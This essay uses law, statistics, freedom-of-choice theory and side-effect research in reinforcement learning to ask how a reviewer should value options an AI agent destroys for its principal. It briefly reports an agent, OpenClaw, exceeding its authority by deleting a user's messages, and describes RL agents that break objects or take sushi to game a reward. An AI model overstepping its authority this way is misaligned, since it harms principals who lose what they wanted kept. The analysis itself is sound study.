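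A letter from before the operation is much stronger evidence. Suppose half of the patients who would have refused left such a letter, compared with one in 200 of the others. About 25 of the patients who would have refused then have both testimony and a letter, as do about four of those who would have accepted. A patient with both is about 85% likely to be right that they would have refused.

| How the jury decides | Refusers who wrongly lose | Accepters who wrongly win | Total errors |
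|---|---|---|---|
| By what most patients would do | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| By believing everyone who says they would have refused | 0 | 855 | 855 |
| By also requiring a record from before the operation | 25 | 4 | 29 |

On these numbers, the D.C. Circuit was right to distrust testimony. Following the majority is far more accurate than believing everyone but, as with the single rule for incapacitated patients, all its errors fall on people with unusual wishes. Requiring an earlier record makes fewer errors in total and lets half of those people win, though the rest still lose because they never wrote anything down.

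A reviewer of an agent's work can also look for evidence from before the loss. The principal's later statements deserve some weight too, but less if she has a reason to exaggerate. A person who lost old messages and wants no compensation can still be misled by hindsight, but she may be a better witness than a patient suing for damages.

### Reasonable agents and unusual principals

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others (their principals), uses a reasonable person differently. Section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, covers the scope of an agent's authority. An agent may do what the principal's words and conduct indicate, and what is necessary to achieve the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act.

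If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning applies, however unusual it is. Otherwise, the standard is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood the principal. The reasonableness requirement therefore applies to the agent's interpretation, not to the principal's tastes.

Suppose Vera hires someone to clear out her garage and tells him that she keeps broken clocks. He has no authority to throw one away, even though most people would call it rubbish. If she has never mentioned clocks and nothing in the garage suggests that she values them, he may reasonably think he can throw them out. Her silence affects whether he exceeds his authority by throwing one out, but she loses a clock she wanted in both cases and minds just as much.

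The rule depends on what the agent understood when he acted, so it also protects him from being held to a wish the principal revealed only afterwards. For the same reason, he cannot defend himself with an interpretation he thought of later.

The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents, so section 2.02 does not apply directly to an AI agent. The section is still a good standard for judging an AI agent's conduct. By that standard, OpenClaw clearly exceeded its authority in Summer Yue's inbox, regardless of how much the messages mattered to her.

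## Damages for lost earnings: which group a person is compared with

Vera could tell the court what she would have chosen, but an injured three-year-old can't say what work he would have done as an adult, and hardly anything in his life so far helps to predict it. To estimate his lost earnings, a court must rely almost entirely on data about other people, so the award depends on which people the experts choose.

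Damages are supposed to put the injured person where he would have been without the injury. Betsey (2020), in *Compensating vs. Making One Whole*, describes how forensic economists, who estimate such losses for courts, approach a child with no earnings history. In outline:

1. They predict how much education he would have had, largely from his parents' education and social background.
2. They look up what people with that education earn at each age.
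3. They use other tables to estimate how long he would have lived and how many of those years he would have worked.
4. They allow for wage growth and subtract whatever he can still earn.

Many of these tables have separate versions for men and women, and some have separate versions for racial and ethnic groups. They also describe present or past earnings. One Census Bureau estimate of lifetime earnings adds up the median earnings of eight five-year age groups, from 25 to 64, in a single period and multiplies the sum by five. Applied to a three-year-old, this method uses the oldest group's earnings to estimate what he would earn about 60 years later.

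### The boy in the Brooklyn apartment

Federal judge Jack Weinstein's opinion in *G.M.M. v. Kimpson* (2015) concerns a boy who absorbed lead dust in a rented apartment in Brooklyn. The boy was not yet four when Weinstein presided over the trial. The jury found the landlord liable, and much of the argument over damages was about whether the boy would have gone to university.

The landlord's lawyer pointed out that the boy was Hispanic and cited a study in which about 7.4% of Hispanic men earned a master's degree. His own economist, Bernard Lentz, had a different source, in which 2.1% of Hispanic men had a master's degree or higher and 13.1% had at least a bachelor's degree. Even within one ethnic group, the figure for master's degrees depended heavily on the source, perhaps because the two sources covered different ages or years.

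The boy's mother had a master's degree and his father a bachelor's degree. Kenneth Reagles, the family's expert on vocational rehabilitation, also found out how much education 14 of the boy's relatives had. By his account, all had finished high school, 60% had a bachelor's degree and 30% a master's. He thought the boy would have had a moderately high chance of earning a master's degree.

Lentz eventually estimated the loss at $2,509,542 if the boy would have earned a bachelor's degree and $1,384,776 if he would have stopped at high school. If those were the only possibilities, the expected loss would be about $1.53 million using the 13.1% chance of a degree from the ethnic table, and about $2.06 million using a 60% chance taken from the relatives. The choice of group changes the expected loss by about half a million dollars, although the child and the economist's estimates are the same.

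Weinstein stopped the cross-examination and called "Hispanics" too general a category. "We have professors as well as gardeners who are Hispanics," he said. He told the jury and experts to rely on the boy's own circumstances, such as his mother's degree and the kind of family he came from. He held that using ethnicity to reduce damages violates the constitutional guarantees of equal protection and due process. Reagles said dropping the ethnic figures would not materially change his opinion. The jury awarded $2,005,000 in total.

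Weinstein described this as treating the boy as an individual, but the boy still had no record of his own. His mother's degree is evidence about his future only because researchers have compared many other parents with their children. "Children of graduates" is also a reference class, though probably a better one, because parents' education is more directly connected to a child's schooling than an ethnic label is.

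The judge's method also happened to favour this boy. It would probably give a smaller award to another Hispanic child in the building who had the same amount of lead in his blood but whose parents had left school at 16. Weinstein quotes the legal scholar Laura Greenberg's warning that judging poor and minority children by what their relatives achieved reinforces past discrimination.

The average for Hispanic men lowered the boy's forecast, but ethnic data could also have raised it. Reagles testified that Hispanic children are especially likely to get more education than their parents, since many of their families arrived only one or two generations ago.

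### Same person, different group

Weinstein's ruling followed his own earlier opinion in *McMillan v. City of New York* (2008), which was about life expectancy rather than earnings. A ferry crash had left James McMillan quadriplegic, and the cost of his care depended on how long he would live. The evidence at trial included statistics suggesting that African-Americans with spinal cord injuries die sooner than others with such injuries.

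Weinstein rejected the race-based figures, partly because he thought race a poor guide to how long someone will live. Income and neighbourhood account for much of the difference in life expectancy between black and white Americans, and in one study he cites, African-Americans in the better-off parts of New York City lived as long as white people nationally. He also noted that the award would buy McMillan better care than the average quadriplegic gets, so how long past patients lived was a poor guide to how long he would live.

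He instead used predictions for men in general, particularly men with quadriplegia, so the comparison reflected McMillan's sex and injury but not his race. The opinion quotes the law professor Jennifer Wriggins, who wrote that any use of a group to project someone's future "involves normative judgments" about which group is relevant.

*Valuing the Lives of Plaintiffs of Color in Tort Law* (Ayotitla and Pesek, 2023) describes a case in which changing the comparison group changed the estimate of lost earnings. A drunk driver in Utah killed Brian Johnson, a young Native American man who had recently finished high school. The court's expert first estimated his lost earnings at $433,562, using earnings for Native American men that were 58% of the average for high-school graduates. The judge asked the expert to leave out race and sex. The expert then used the wages of all American workers and arrived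 at $744,442. The judge based the award on figures calculated this way.

### The case for group tables

If damages should replace what someone would have earned, they should reflect the labour market as it is, including its discrimination. Suppose employers would have paid Johnson 58% of the average. An award based on the average then gives his family more than he would have earned, and the driver, who had no part in setting wages, pays the difference. Supporters of group tables also argue that accurate awards give people the right incentive to be careful. In a 2009 survey, some forensic economists said that avoiding these tables would be political correctness rather than sound practice.

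Betsey describes a survey about estimating lost earnings for a two-year-old African-American boy who would never be able to work. He reports that 44% of respondents would have used data specific to the boy's race, 92% would have used data specific to his sex, and 8% would have used neither.

Group tables can also raise an award. Betsey gives life expectancy at birth as 79.3 years for Hispanic men, 76.6 for white men and 72.2 for black men. An expert who used the Hispanic figures throughout for the boy in Brooklyn would have predicted less education but a longer life.

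### The case against them

A table of past earnings shows what employers paid people, which may be much less than those people could have earned under fairer conditions. Using it to estimate a child's future earnings assumes that the gap will last through his working life. Such tables may also be old. In 2014, New York's standard jury instructions still included estimates of working life based on data from 1979 and 1980, while the boy in Brooklyn would probably have started work in the 2030s.

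Lower awards for some groups also make it cheaper to injure their members. Lead paint mostly harms poor black and Hispanic children. If courts use race to estimate these children's lost earnings, landlords have less reason to remove the paint from their homes. Weinstein takes this argument from the law professor Martha Chamallas, and it holds even if the tables predict earnings perfectly.

The argument from accuracy is fairly strong for a 60-year-old worker, who would have spent his last few working years in today's labour market. It is much weaker for a toddler, as Weinstein recognised when he called such forecasts largely guesswork. But he also accepted that the evidence he excluded was arguably relevant. His ruling makes most sense as a decision mainly about who should bear the cost of past discrimination, and only partly about doubts over the numbers. A reviewer of an agent's work should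 likewise separate what the principal probably lost from what the reviewer is willing to hold against her.

### Laws since 2018

The Oregon Legislature's *HB 4008* (2018) made projections of a plaintiff's future earnings inadmissible if they take race or ethnicity into account, but it does not mention gender. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 41* (2019) went further by prohibiting reductions in damages for lost earnings based on race, ethnicity or gender. In *California Bars the Calculation of Tort Damages Based on Race, Gender and Ethnicity*, Engstrom and Rabin (2019) called California's law the first of its kind, which is true only if Oregon's narrower law does not count.

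New Jersey's version, *Prohibiting discrimination in calculation of certain damages* (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2021), adds gender identity or expression and sexual orientation to California's list. It also forbids courts to base damages on statistical tables alone unless all parties agree. A federal bill that Senator Cory Booker introduced in June 2025 would stop federal courts from using race, ethnicity or sex to lower or raise an award for future earnings, according to the summary on congress.wiki (2025).

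California and New Jersey forbid only reductions in damages, so a plaintiff may still be able to use a group table that helps her. Neither law specifies which group experts should use instead. They could use the average for all workers, which would raise most women's awards but might lower a man's. Or they could use men's figures for everyone, as the administrator of the September 11 compensation fund did when he estimated how long the victims would have worked. Both laws also let experts use parents' education, which varies with ethnicity.

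### The reference class problem

Every person belongs to many groups, and outcomes occur at different rates in different groups. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn gave the example of an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. If the move harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis, he can't use either figure to decide whether to go, because he belongs to both groups.

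In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. In Venn's example, that class would be Englishmen with tuberculosis, if enough of them had gone to Madeira. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't define "reliable", and it doesn't cover cases where there are good figures for two overlapping groups but none for the people who belong to both.

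Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem arises for other interpretations of probability as well as for the one that treats probabilities as frequencies. If a probability is a physical tendency, someone has to specify the conditions that produce the tendency. If it is the support that evidence gives to a claim, someone has to specify the evidence. Treating probabilities as mere personal opinions can avoid the problem, but it gives no guidance about which opinions to hold.

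Hájek concludes that conditional probabilities are the basic kind. On this view, the chance that Yue would miss an old message is always a chance given some condition, such as that she is a manager or that she kept the message for six years. This removes the puzzle about which figure is the true one, but a reviewer still has to act on one of them and should at least state its condition when reporting it.

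### Choosing a class as statisticians choose a model

In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), the law professor Edward Cheng argues that picking a class amounts to picking a statistical model, because it means deciding which characteristics may affect the prediction. Courts could therefore compare classes the way statisticians compare models, with methods that reward a good fit to the data and penalise extra complexity. Cheng adds that a judge only has to choose the better of the two classes the parties propose, not find the best possible one.

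One of the cases Cheng discusses was also Weinstein's. Charles Shonubi had smuggled heroin through Kennedy Airport, and his sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier undetected trips. Weinstein used data on other Nigerian couriers arrested at the same airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but under Cheng's method toll collectors in general would have been a useless comparison group, because knowing that someone collects tolls would hardly improve a prediction of how much heroin a courier carries.

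To see how much a reviewer can learn from the method, suppose an agent has deleted something that gave its principal an option. The mail provider knows how many users with that option have ever used it.

| Comparison group | People | Share who used the option | Standard error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 50,000 | 4% | 0.1 points | 0.04/λ |
| Same profession | 400 | 12% | 1.6 points | 0.13/λ |
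| Same profession, age and region | 9 | 33% (3 people) | 16 points | 0.41/λ |

The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of people. The last column applies the logit formula for a lost option, −ln(1 − p)/λ, as though everyone in a group had the same probability of using it. The narrowest group gives a loss about ten times as large as the widest group does, but it has only nine people, so its true rate could easily be below 10% or above 60%.

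Under Akaike's information criterion, a common way of comparing models, adding another rate is justified only if it raises the logarithm of the data's probability by more than 1. Giving the profession its own rate raises it by about 22, so the profession clearly belongs in the model. Also giving the nine people their own rate raises it by a further 1.4, which is barely enough. With 50,000 users, BIC, another common criterion, requires an increase of about 5.4, so the extra rate would be left out. The choice between 12% and 33% therefore depends on which criterion the reviewer prefers.

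### Using all the groups at once

A reviewer can use more than one of these groups. Partial pooling applies shrinkage to nested groups, moving each small group's rate toward the rate of the larger group that contains it.

Suppose the reviewer starts from the profession's 12% and gives it as much weight as data on 20 people. That is like having already seen 20 people, of whom 2.4 used the option. Adding the nine people, three of whom used it, gives

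(2.4 + 3)/(20 + 9) = 5.4/29, or about 19%.

The expected loss is then about 0.21/λ. The reviewer could pull the profession's own rate toward the 4% rate for all users in the same way, but with 400 people it would fall only to 11.6%.

The weight of 20 reflects an assumption that the true rates of small groups within the profession have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 13 points, the prior would count as about five people and the estimate would be 26%. If it were 3 points, the prior would count as about 100 people and the estimate would be 14%. The provider can estimate the standard deviation from other small groups in the profession instead of assuming it.

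Partial pooling makes the choice of comparison group matter less, but someone still has to choose the sequence of groups. Grouping people by region before profession could give a different answer, and pooling can't account for a characteristic that nobody recorded.

### When people never had the option

The figures in the example cover only people who had the option. A provider may not know who had it, so low use can mean that people couldn't use the option rather than that they didn't want it. Wage tables have the same defect when they include people whom employers kept out of better jobs.

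Suppose that 4% of all users have opened a scanned document more than a year old, but only 2% of blind users have. A reviewer who concluded that blind people care less about old scans could be wrong, because many scans are just pictures of text, which screen-reading software may not be able to read aloud. If only one blind user in ten had software that could read them, and only those users opened any, the rate among blind users who could use the scans was 20%. A blind principal who is about to get such software could lose a great deal if an agent deletes her scans.

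The reviewer should therefore divide by the number of people who could have used the option, if anyone knows that number. This may still not be enough, because the few who had access may have been unusually keen to use it. This calculation would also miss people who had given up on scans after years of being unable to read them.

Chamallas's point about landlords applies here too. If developers penalise an agent less for deleting things that a group seldom uses, the agent will learn to be less careful with that group's files. Its deletions will then reduce the group's use further, so the next round of data will seem to confirm the low estimate.

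A reviewer could borrow California's approach and let membership of a disadvantaged group raise an estimate but never lower it. This would protect people whose low use reflects past exclusion. It would also overestimate some losses, so an agent following it would ask more unnecessary questions and keep more useless material. These drawbacks seem acceptable for legal documents or medical records, but probably not for discount codes.

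### Choosing the group after the loss

In the Brooklyn case, both sides hired their experts after the injury, when each knew which answer would help it. The landlord's lawyer compared the process to an accordion that the expert stretches further and further before squeezing it into one probability. He was describing Reagles's method, but any expert has the same freedom.

Small groups make the temptation worse. Suppose the true rate of using the option is 12% throughout the principal's profession, and a reviewer can divide some of its members into 20 separate groups of nine by age, region, employer and so on. There is an 82% chance that three or more people used the option in at least one group, and it is almost certain that nobody used it in at least one other. Using real data about people who resemble the principal in some way, a reviewer who wants to blame the agent can probably report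 a rate of 33% or more, while one who wants to excuse it can report zero.

Even an honest reviewer who already knows that the principal is upset will find it natural to look for people who would also have been upset, and to stop looking after finding them.

The best protection is to settle the method before the agent starts work. Whoever oversees the agent should write down which groups count, how much weight each gets and which facts about the principal the reviewer may use. They can test the choice beforehand on people who have said what they value, by hiding some of those people's answers and checking which groups best predict the hidden ones. They should look at the errors for unusual people as well as the average error.

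Groups fixed in advance can still be the wrong ones. The agent may close off an option that nobody foresaw, and the reviewer then has to choose a group afterwards. In that case, the reviewer can report the estimate for every reasonable group. If the estimates range from 4% to 33%, that range is more informative than any single figure.

The reviewer can still use new evidence about the principal herself. If she wrote to a colleague before the loss that she would need the document in March, that matters whether or not anyone had planned for it.

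### Similar backgrounds or similar choices

Age, profession and region are easy to record, but they may have little to do with what someone wants to keep. Collaborative filtering compares people by their past choices instead. This can give a relevant group that is also large, because people from any profession or region can belong to it.

Suppose that 2,000 of the provider's users, like the principal, have kept every contract they received, and that 30% of them used the option. The standard error of that percentage is about 1 percentage point. For most purposes, these users are a better comparison group than the nine people who share the principal's profession, age and region.

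Venn's problem also arises again here, since the principal belongs to a profession with a rate of 12% and a group of contract-keepers with a rate of 30%, and neither group contains the other. If her profession uses the option more only because its members tend to keep contracts, knowing her profession adds no information and the estimate should stay at 30%. If the two facts are independent evidence, each multiplies the odds of use, and the estimate rises to about 58%. The provider would need data on people who belong to both groups to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

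The digital-twin studies suggest that a record of what people have said and done can predict their answers better than demographics can, mainly when the record is closely related to the question. A habit of keeping contracts is closely related to lost earnings, but a taste for jazz probably is not.

Past choices are also fairer evidence in one respect, because the principal made them herself and can explain them or correct the record. For example, she may have kept every contract only because an employer required it. She can answer a table of average earnings only by showing that she differs from the average.

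But people's choices can reflect exclusion too. Someone who could never afford to travel has no record of paying for a refundable ticket, and a system that matches her with other people who never bought one may mistake her lack of money for a lack of interest. The match may even reproduce an ethnic or income group that the designers deliberately left out. This is harder to notice and object to than a table labelled "Hispanic", because a matrix-factorisation model has no named groups.

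A new user has no past choices, so the reviewer may have to start with data from people in the same demographic group or from everyone. Similarly, the boy in Brooklyn had made no choices that could help a court predict his career, so the damages depended heavily on whether the jury compared him with his relatives or with Hispanic men in general.

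## Options some reasonable person might want: rankings of freedom and penalties on side effects

Courts and statisticians choose a comparison group to predict what one person would have wanted or earned. Two other fields value options without predicting this. Economists who study freedom of choice compare the sets of options open to people, and computer scientists have trained agents to keep later tasks possible, whatever those tasks turn out to be. Both approaches still require someone to decide which wants count, but that decision is easier to overlook.

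### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking menus by how much freedom they offer. A menu is a set of options from which a person can choose one. Gekker and Piggins (2009), in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, put the axioms roughly like this:

1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
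2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Ranking menus by their number of options is the only transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms. A ranking is transitive if, whenever menu A ranks above menu B and B ranks above menu C, A also ranks above C.

The second axiom implies that {b, c} offers more freedom than {b}. The third preserves this ranking when we add option a to both menus, so {a, b, c} offers more freedom than {a, b}. An extra option therefore always increases freedom. The first axiom implies that {a} and {c} offer the same freedom, and the third implies that {a, b} and {c, b} do too. Swapping one option for another therefore never changes the amount of freedom, so all menus of the same size are equal.

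Suppose a folder holds a lease, a birth certificate and eight expired discount codes. Under this ranking, deleting the lease counts the same as deleting a discount code, because each removes one of the principal's ten options.

The economist Amartya Sen attacked the first two axioms because they ignore what people prefer. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) illustrate this kind of criticism with two menus, one containing only a good apple and the other only a rotten one. The counting rule ranks the two menus equally. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting "naive", although they found their axioms plausible.

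Counting options makes most sense when nobody knows anything about the person's preferences. A reviewer judging an unlisted option is in nearly that position, but usually knows something about the options themselves, such as that a discount code has expired.

Standard economics, at the other extreme, ranks menus by the person's favourite option in each. Losing any other option then makes the menu no worse. That may be right, but a reviewer who already knew the principal's favourite would have little need for a theory of freedom.

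### Options that some reasonable person would choose

Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, considered every ranking of the options that a reasonable person might have. In the version Ferreira and colleagues describe, an option adds to freedom only if it ranks first in at least one of these rankings. No reasonable person prefers a rotten apple to a good one, so a rotten apple adds no freedom to a menu that already has a good one.

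Suppose an agent is holding four tickets for a client who has not said how she likes to travel, and three orderings seem reasonable.

| Traveller | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | Morning flight | Evening flight | Night train | Bus |
| Short of money | Bus | Night train | Evening flight | Morning flight |
| Afraid of flying | Night train | Bus | Evening flight | Morning flight |

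Three of the tickets are someone's first choice. We can measure a loss by counting how many of those three the client still has afterwards. Losing the morning flight, the bus or the night train lowers the count by one, and losing the evening flight doesn't change it.

The reviewer needs to keep using the original three first choices after the agent loses the morning flight. If the reviewer draws up a new list, the evening flight becomes the hurried traveller's first choice, so there are again three first choices and the loss seems not to matter. A 2010 ranking by Puppe and Xu avoids this mistake by judging the menus before and after the loss against all the options in either.

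The order of losses can still change the total. If the agent loses the evening flight and then the morning flight, a reviewer who assesses one loss at a time counts zero for the first and one for the second. If the morning flight is lost first, the reviewer counts one for each, because the evening flight is then the hurried traveller's best remaining choice. Anyone reviewing a long log of deletions should therefore also compare the options available at the start with those left at the end.

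The rule can't measure how much worse the next-best option is. Losing the morning flight counts as one lost option whether the next flight leaves an hour later or arrives after the meeting has ended.

### The average person and the rare one

Now suppose that 60% of clients are in a hurry, 39% are short of money and 1% are afraid of flying. Each would lose $50 by having to take their second choice.

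| Ticket lost | Clients who rank it first | Cost by counting all options | Cost by the reasonable-person rule | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning flight | 60% | 1 | 1 | $30.00 |
| Bus | 39% | 1 | 1 | $19.50 |
| Night train | 1% | 1 | 1 | $0.50 |
| Evening flight | 0% | 1 | 0 | $0.00 |

Under the reasonable-person rule, the night train counts as much as the morning flight. Losing the night train costs clients an average of 50 cents each, because 99 in 100 lose nothing and the other loses $50.

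When the agent knows nothing about a client, the average is the better estimate of the client's loss. It also reflects how badly people need an option. If someone afraid of flying would lose $1,000 without the train, the average rises to $10, while the count stays at one. But an average that small is easy to dismiss, and a reviewer who sees only the average may never consider who would bear the loss.

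The reasonable-person rule can produce a list of options that an agent should not discard without thinking. The average can then help the agent decide which of them are worth asking about.

The list is only useful if the set of reasonable orderings is fairly small. With enough different travellers, every ticket is somebody's first choice, and the rule just counts tickets. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) compares these rankings by how many preference orderings they use. Counting uses none, the standard economic ranking uses one, and a third ranking, called effective freedom, uses several.

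Under effective freedom, one menu offers at least as much as another only if every preference ordering agrees. Suppose a client can choose between a morning flight and a bus, and the agent replaces the flight with a night train. A hurried traveller is worse off and one who is afraid of flying is better off, so effective freedom doesn't rank either menu above the other. That reflects a real disagreement between the travellers, but a reviewer who has to reach a verdict needs some way to weigh them against each other, such as by how common each type is.

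### Do people care about options they would never choose?

Ferreira and colleagues asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals available to two otherwise identical patients. Each hospital had a staff rating and a comfort rating. Participants said which patient had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and which patient had the better insurance plan overall.

When judging freedom, 68% of participants mostly followed rules based on the number of hospitals, and only 3% followed rules based on what people might reasonably prefer. When judging the plans overall, 37% mostly looked at the quality of the best hospital, 16% at the number of hospitals and 16% at what people might reasonably prefer.

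In one question, participants compared a menu of two good hospitals with the same menu plus a hospital rated 20% for staff and 30% for comfort. Just over half thought the extra hospital gave the patient more freedom, but only a quarter thought it made the plan better, and slightly more than a quarter thought it made the plan worse. Still, 85% of participants judged a larger menu better overall at least once when, by their own answers, its best hospital was no better than the smaller menu's.

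If people feel the same about their own options, estimating a loss by how much worse the next-best option is will miss something they care about. But the participants were judging imaginary patients, and they had answered a question about freedom just before the one about the plan. They also seemed to rely on their own preferences between hospitals when judging for others. A reviewer applying a reasonable-principal standard may do the same.

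A larger menu can also be worse if someone else does the choosing. Gekker and Piggins consider a diner who has never tried monkfish and whose meal is picked at random, with unknown odds. Adding monkfish to the menu may make her worse off. They derive a rule that ranks menus only by the number of such uncertain options, with fewer being better, and acknowledge that it describes an extreme aversion to uncertainty. A principal is in a similar but milder position when her agent chooses for her without knowing her tastes, so keeping more options open for the agent does not always help her.

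### Who decides which preferences are reasonable?

In *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, Costella (2023) reviews several definitions of a reasonable preference. Some require an objective standard. Others count a preference as reasonable if the person might hold it in future, if her social group holds it, or if a large enough share of society does.

The last definition turns the rule into a population prior with a cut-off. If the threshold is 1%, an ordering that 1% of people have receives full protection and one that 0.9% have receives none. An average would give the two almost the same weight. A person whose ordering is slightly too rare therefore loses more protection under the reasonable-person rule than under an average, although the rule seems designed to protect people with unusual orderings.

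Whichever definition a reviewer uses, the rule ignores any preference outside the set a reasonable person might have. It would help Vera, who sings to her late husband, no more than a court that asks what a reasonable patient would have chosen.

Constanze Binder proposes starting from the person's own values instead. An ordering of options is reasonable for her if it never goes against a comparison on which all her values agree. This could protect Vera, since her love for her husband would be one of those values. But Costella points out that people may not know how each of their values ranks the options, and that outsiders have even more trouble telling. The reviewer would need to know a good deal about the principal before applying the method to an unlisted option.

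### Preferences that adapt to a loss

The usual objection to ranking freedom by a person's actual preferences, even when they are known, is that people may stop wanting what they can't have. In Costella's example, Bob prefers being a doctor to being a farmer until a new government bans medical schools, and he then comes to prefer farming. A ranking based on his present preferences implies that he is as free as before, because his favourite career is still available.

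The same could happen to a principal whose agent deletes her old letters. If a reviewer asks about them a year later, she may truthfully say she doesn't miss them. Her answer wouldn't show whether she never cared about the letters or got used to losing them. The reasonable-person rule avoids this difficulty because a reasonable person might want the letters, whatever she says now.

Costella argues that a ranking can use a person's actual preferences and still register Bob's loss. Part of the value of a choice is that people express what they care about by turning other options down. On her account, an extra option adds to this value if three conditions hold:

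- The person can compare it with her best option.
- She isn't indifferent between the two.
- At least one of the things she cares about does not count against it.

Medicine can meet these conditions even after Bob has come to prefer farming. If he still cares about healing people, his choice of farming expresses something that it would not express if farming were his only option.

This account explains well why an option can matter to someone who would not take it. It is less convincing for people who have adapted completely. If nothing Bob cares about counts in favor of medicine any more, the third condition fails and losing that option seems to do him no harm, although his may be the saddest case. The account also requires evidence about what he cares about, preferably from before the loss.

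### Rewarding an agent for keeping later tasks possible

Computer scientists encountered a similar problem when designing artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If its designers reward it for carrying a box across a room but forget to penalize breaking a vase in its path, it may learn to break the vase.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reasoned that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. They gave it an extra reward for keeping possible later tasks achievable:

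extra reward in state s = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s), where Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

Here F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state s. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so tasks that take longer count less and impossible ones don't count at all. β sets the weight of later tasks relative to the current one. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

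Suppose there are 100 equally likely later tasks, each ten steps away, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Each task is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If 20 of them need the vase, breaking it lowers the average value from 0.90 to 0.72.

The agent can earn more of this reward by taking sushi away from a person who is about to eat it, because eating it would make any later task that involves the sushi impossible. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compared the agent's position with a baseline in which it had done nothing from the start. In a predictable environment, the agent then gets credit for each task only up to that task's value under the baseline, so it gains nothing by saving the sushi.

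They tested the method in small grid worlds. The table shows the average number of unwanted effects per run.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck in a corner | Boxes stuck (two) | Boxes stuck (three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Later tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Later tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
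| Later tasks, with baseline, learned approximation | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to its starting point fails when the task requires an irreversible action, because the agent then loses the reward anyway and has no reason to avoid further damage. With the reward for later tasks, the agent avoided every side effect in the worlds where the researchers could calculate that reward exactly. With three boxes, the calculation ran out of memory, and when a neural network approximated the reward instead, the agent still left about one box stuck per run.

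### The list of tasks is a population prior

The sum Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s) averages over what someone might want next, so F serves as a population prior. Krakovna and colleagues gave every possible state of the grid the same probability of being the next goal. When γ is close to 1, each state the agent can still reach is worth nearly 1, and the reward is roughly proportional to the number of reachable states. This is almost the 1990 counting rule, and it has the same defect, since a state in which the lease survives counts no more than one in which a discount code survives.

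The result of weighting states equally also depends on how the programmer describes the world. If the program records an intact vase as being in one of nine places and a broken vase as a single state, breaking the vase removes nine states out of ten. If it records only "intact" or "broken", breaking the vase removes one state out of two, even though the vase and its owner are the same.

The paper leaves the choice of F to later work and suggests learning it from human feedback. A mail provider could estimate it from what users ask for after an agent has tidied their inboxes. Keeping leases would then count for more than keeping discount codes. But a task that one user in a thousand will want would have a weight of only about 0.001, so an agent would give up the ability to do it for a small gain on the current task. The provider would also have to decide whose requests to include.

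The formula also measures what the agent could do later, which may differ from what the principal could do. An agent that moved her letters to a folder only it could open would lose very little reward.

### Randomly generated goals

Attainable utility preservation, another method from the same period, doesn't require a list of plausible tasks. It penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve some extra goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the reward for taking action a in state s as

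R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

R is the reward for the task, and Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the agent could achieve goal i after the action. ∅ means doing nothing, n is the number of goals, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is as large for a gain in ability as for an equal loss.

An earlier version used many random goals in small grid worlds. Turner and colleagues moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which living patterns grow, spread and die. They used a single extra goal, produced by a neural network trained to compress views of the game into one number. Nobody chose this goal to match the green patterns that the agent was supposed to protect.

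| Task | Side effects, compared with the same algorithm without the penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Building, with more green patterns nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |

A simpler penalty on any change from the starting state prevented more damage in two of the tasks, but the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random.

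One arbitrary goal helps a surprising amount. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes many goals harder at once, so almost any goal gives some warning. Collaborative filtering depends on a similar correlation. But a private letter may matter for only one purpose, and then a random goal is very unlikely to reflect its loss.

The penalty also depends on what counts as doing nothing. Turner's formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Moving a message to the trash gets a small penalty, because the agent could easily restore it, and then waiting until the mail service deletes the message after 30 days gets none. Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's position with a world in which it never acted, so their agent would still have a reason to restore the message on day 29.

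### Acting only when every possible preference agrees

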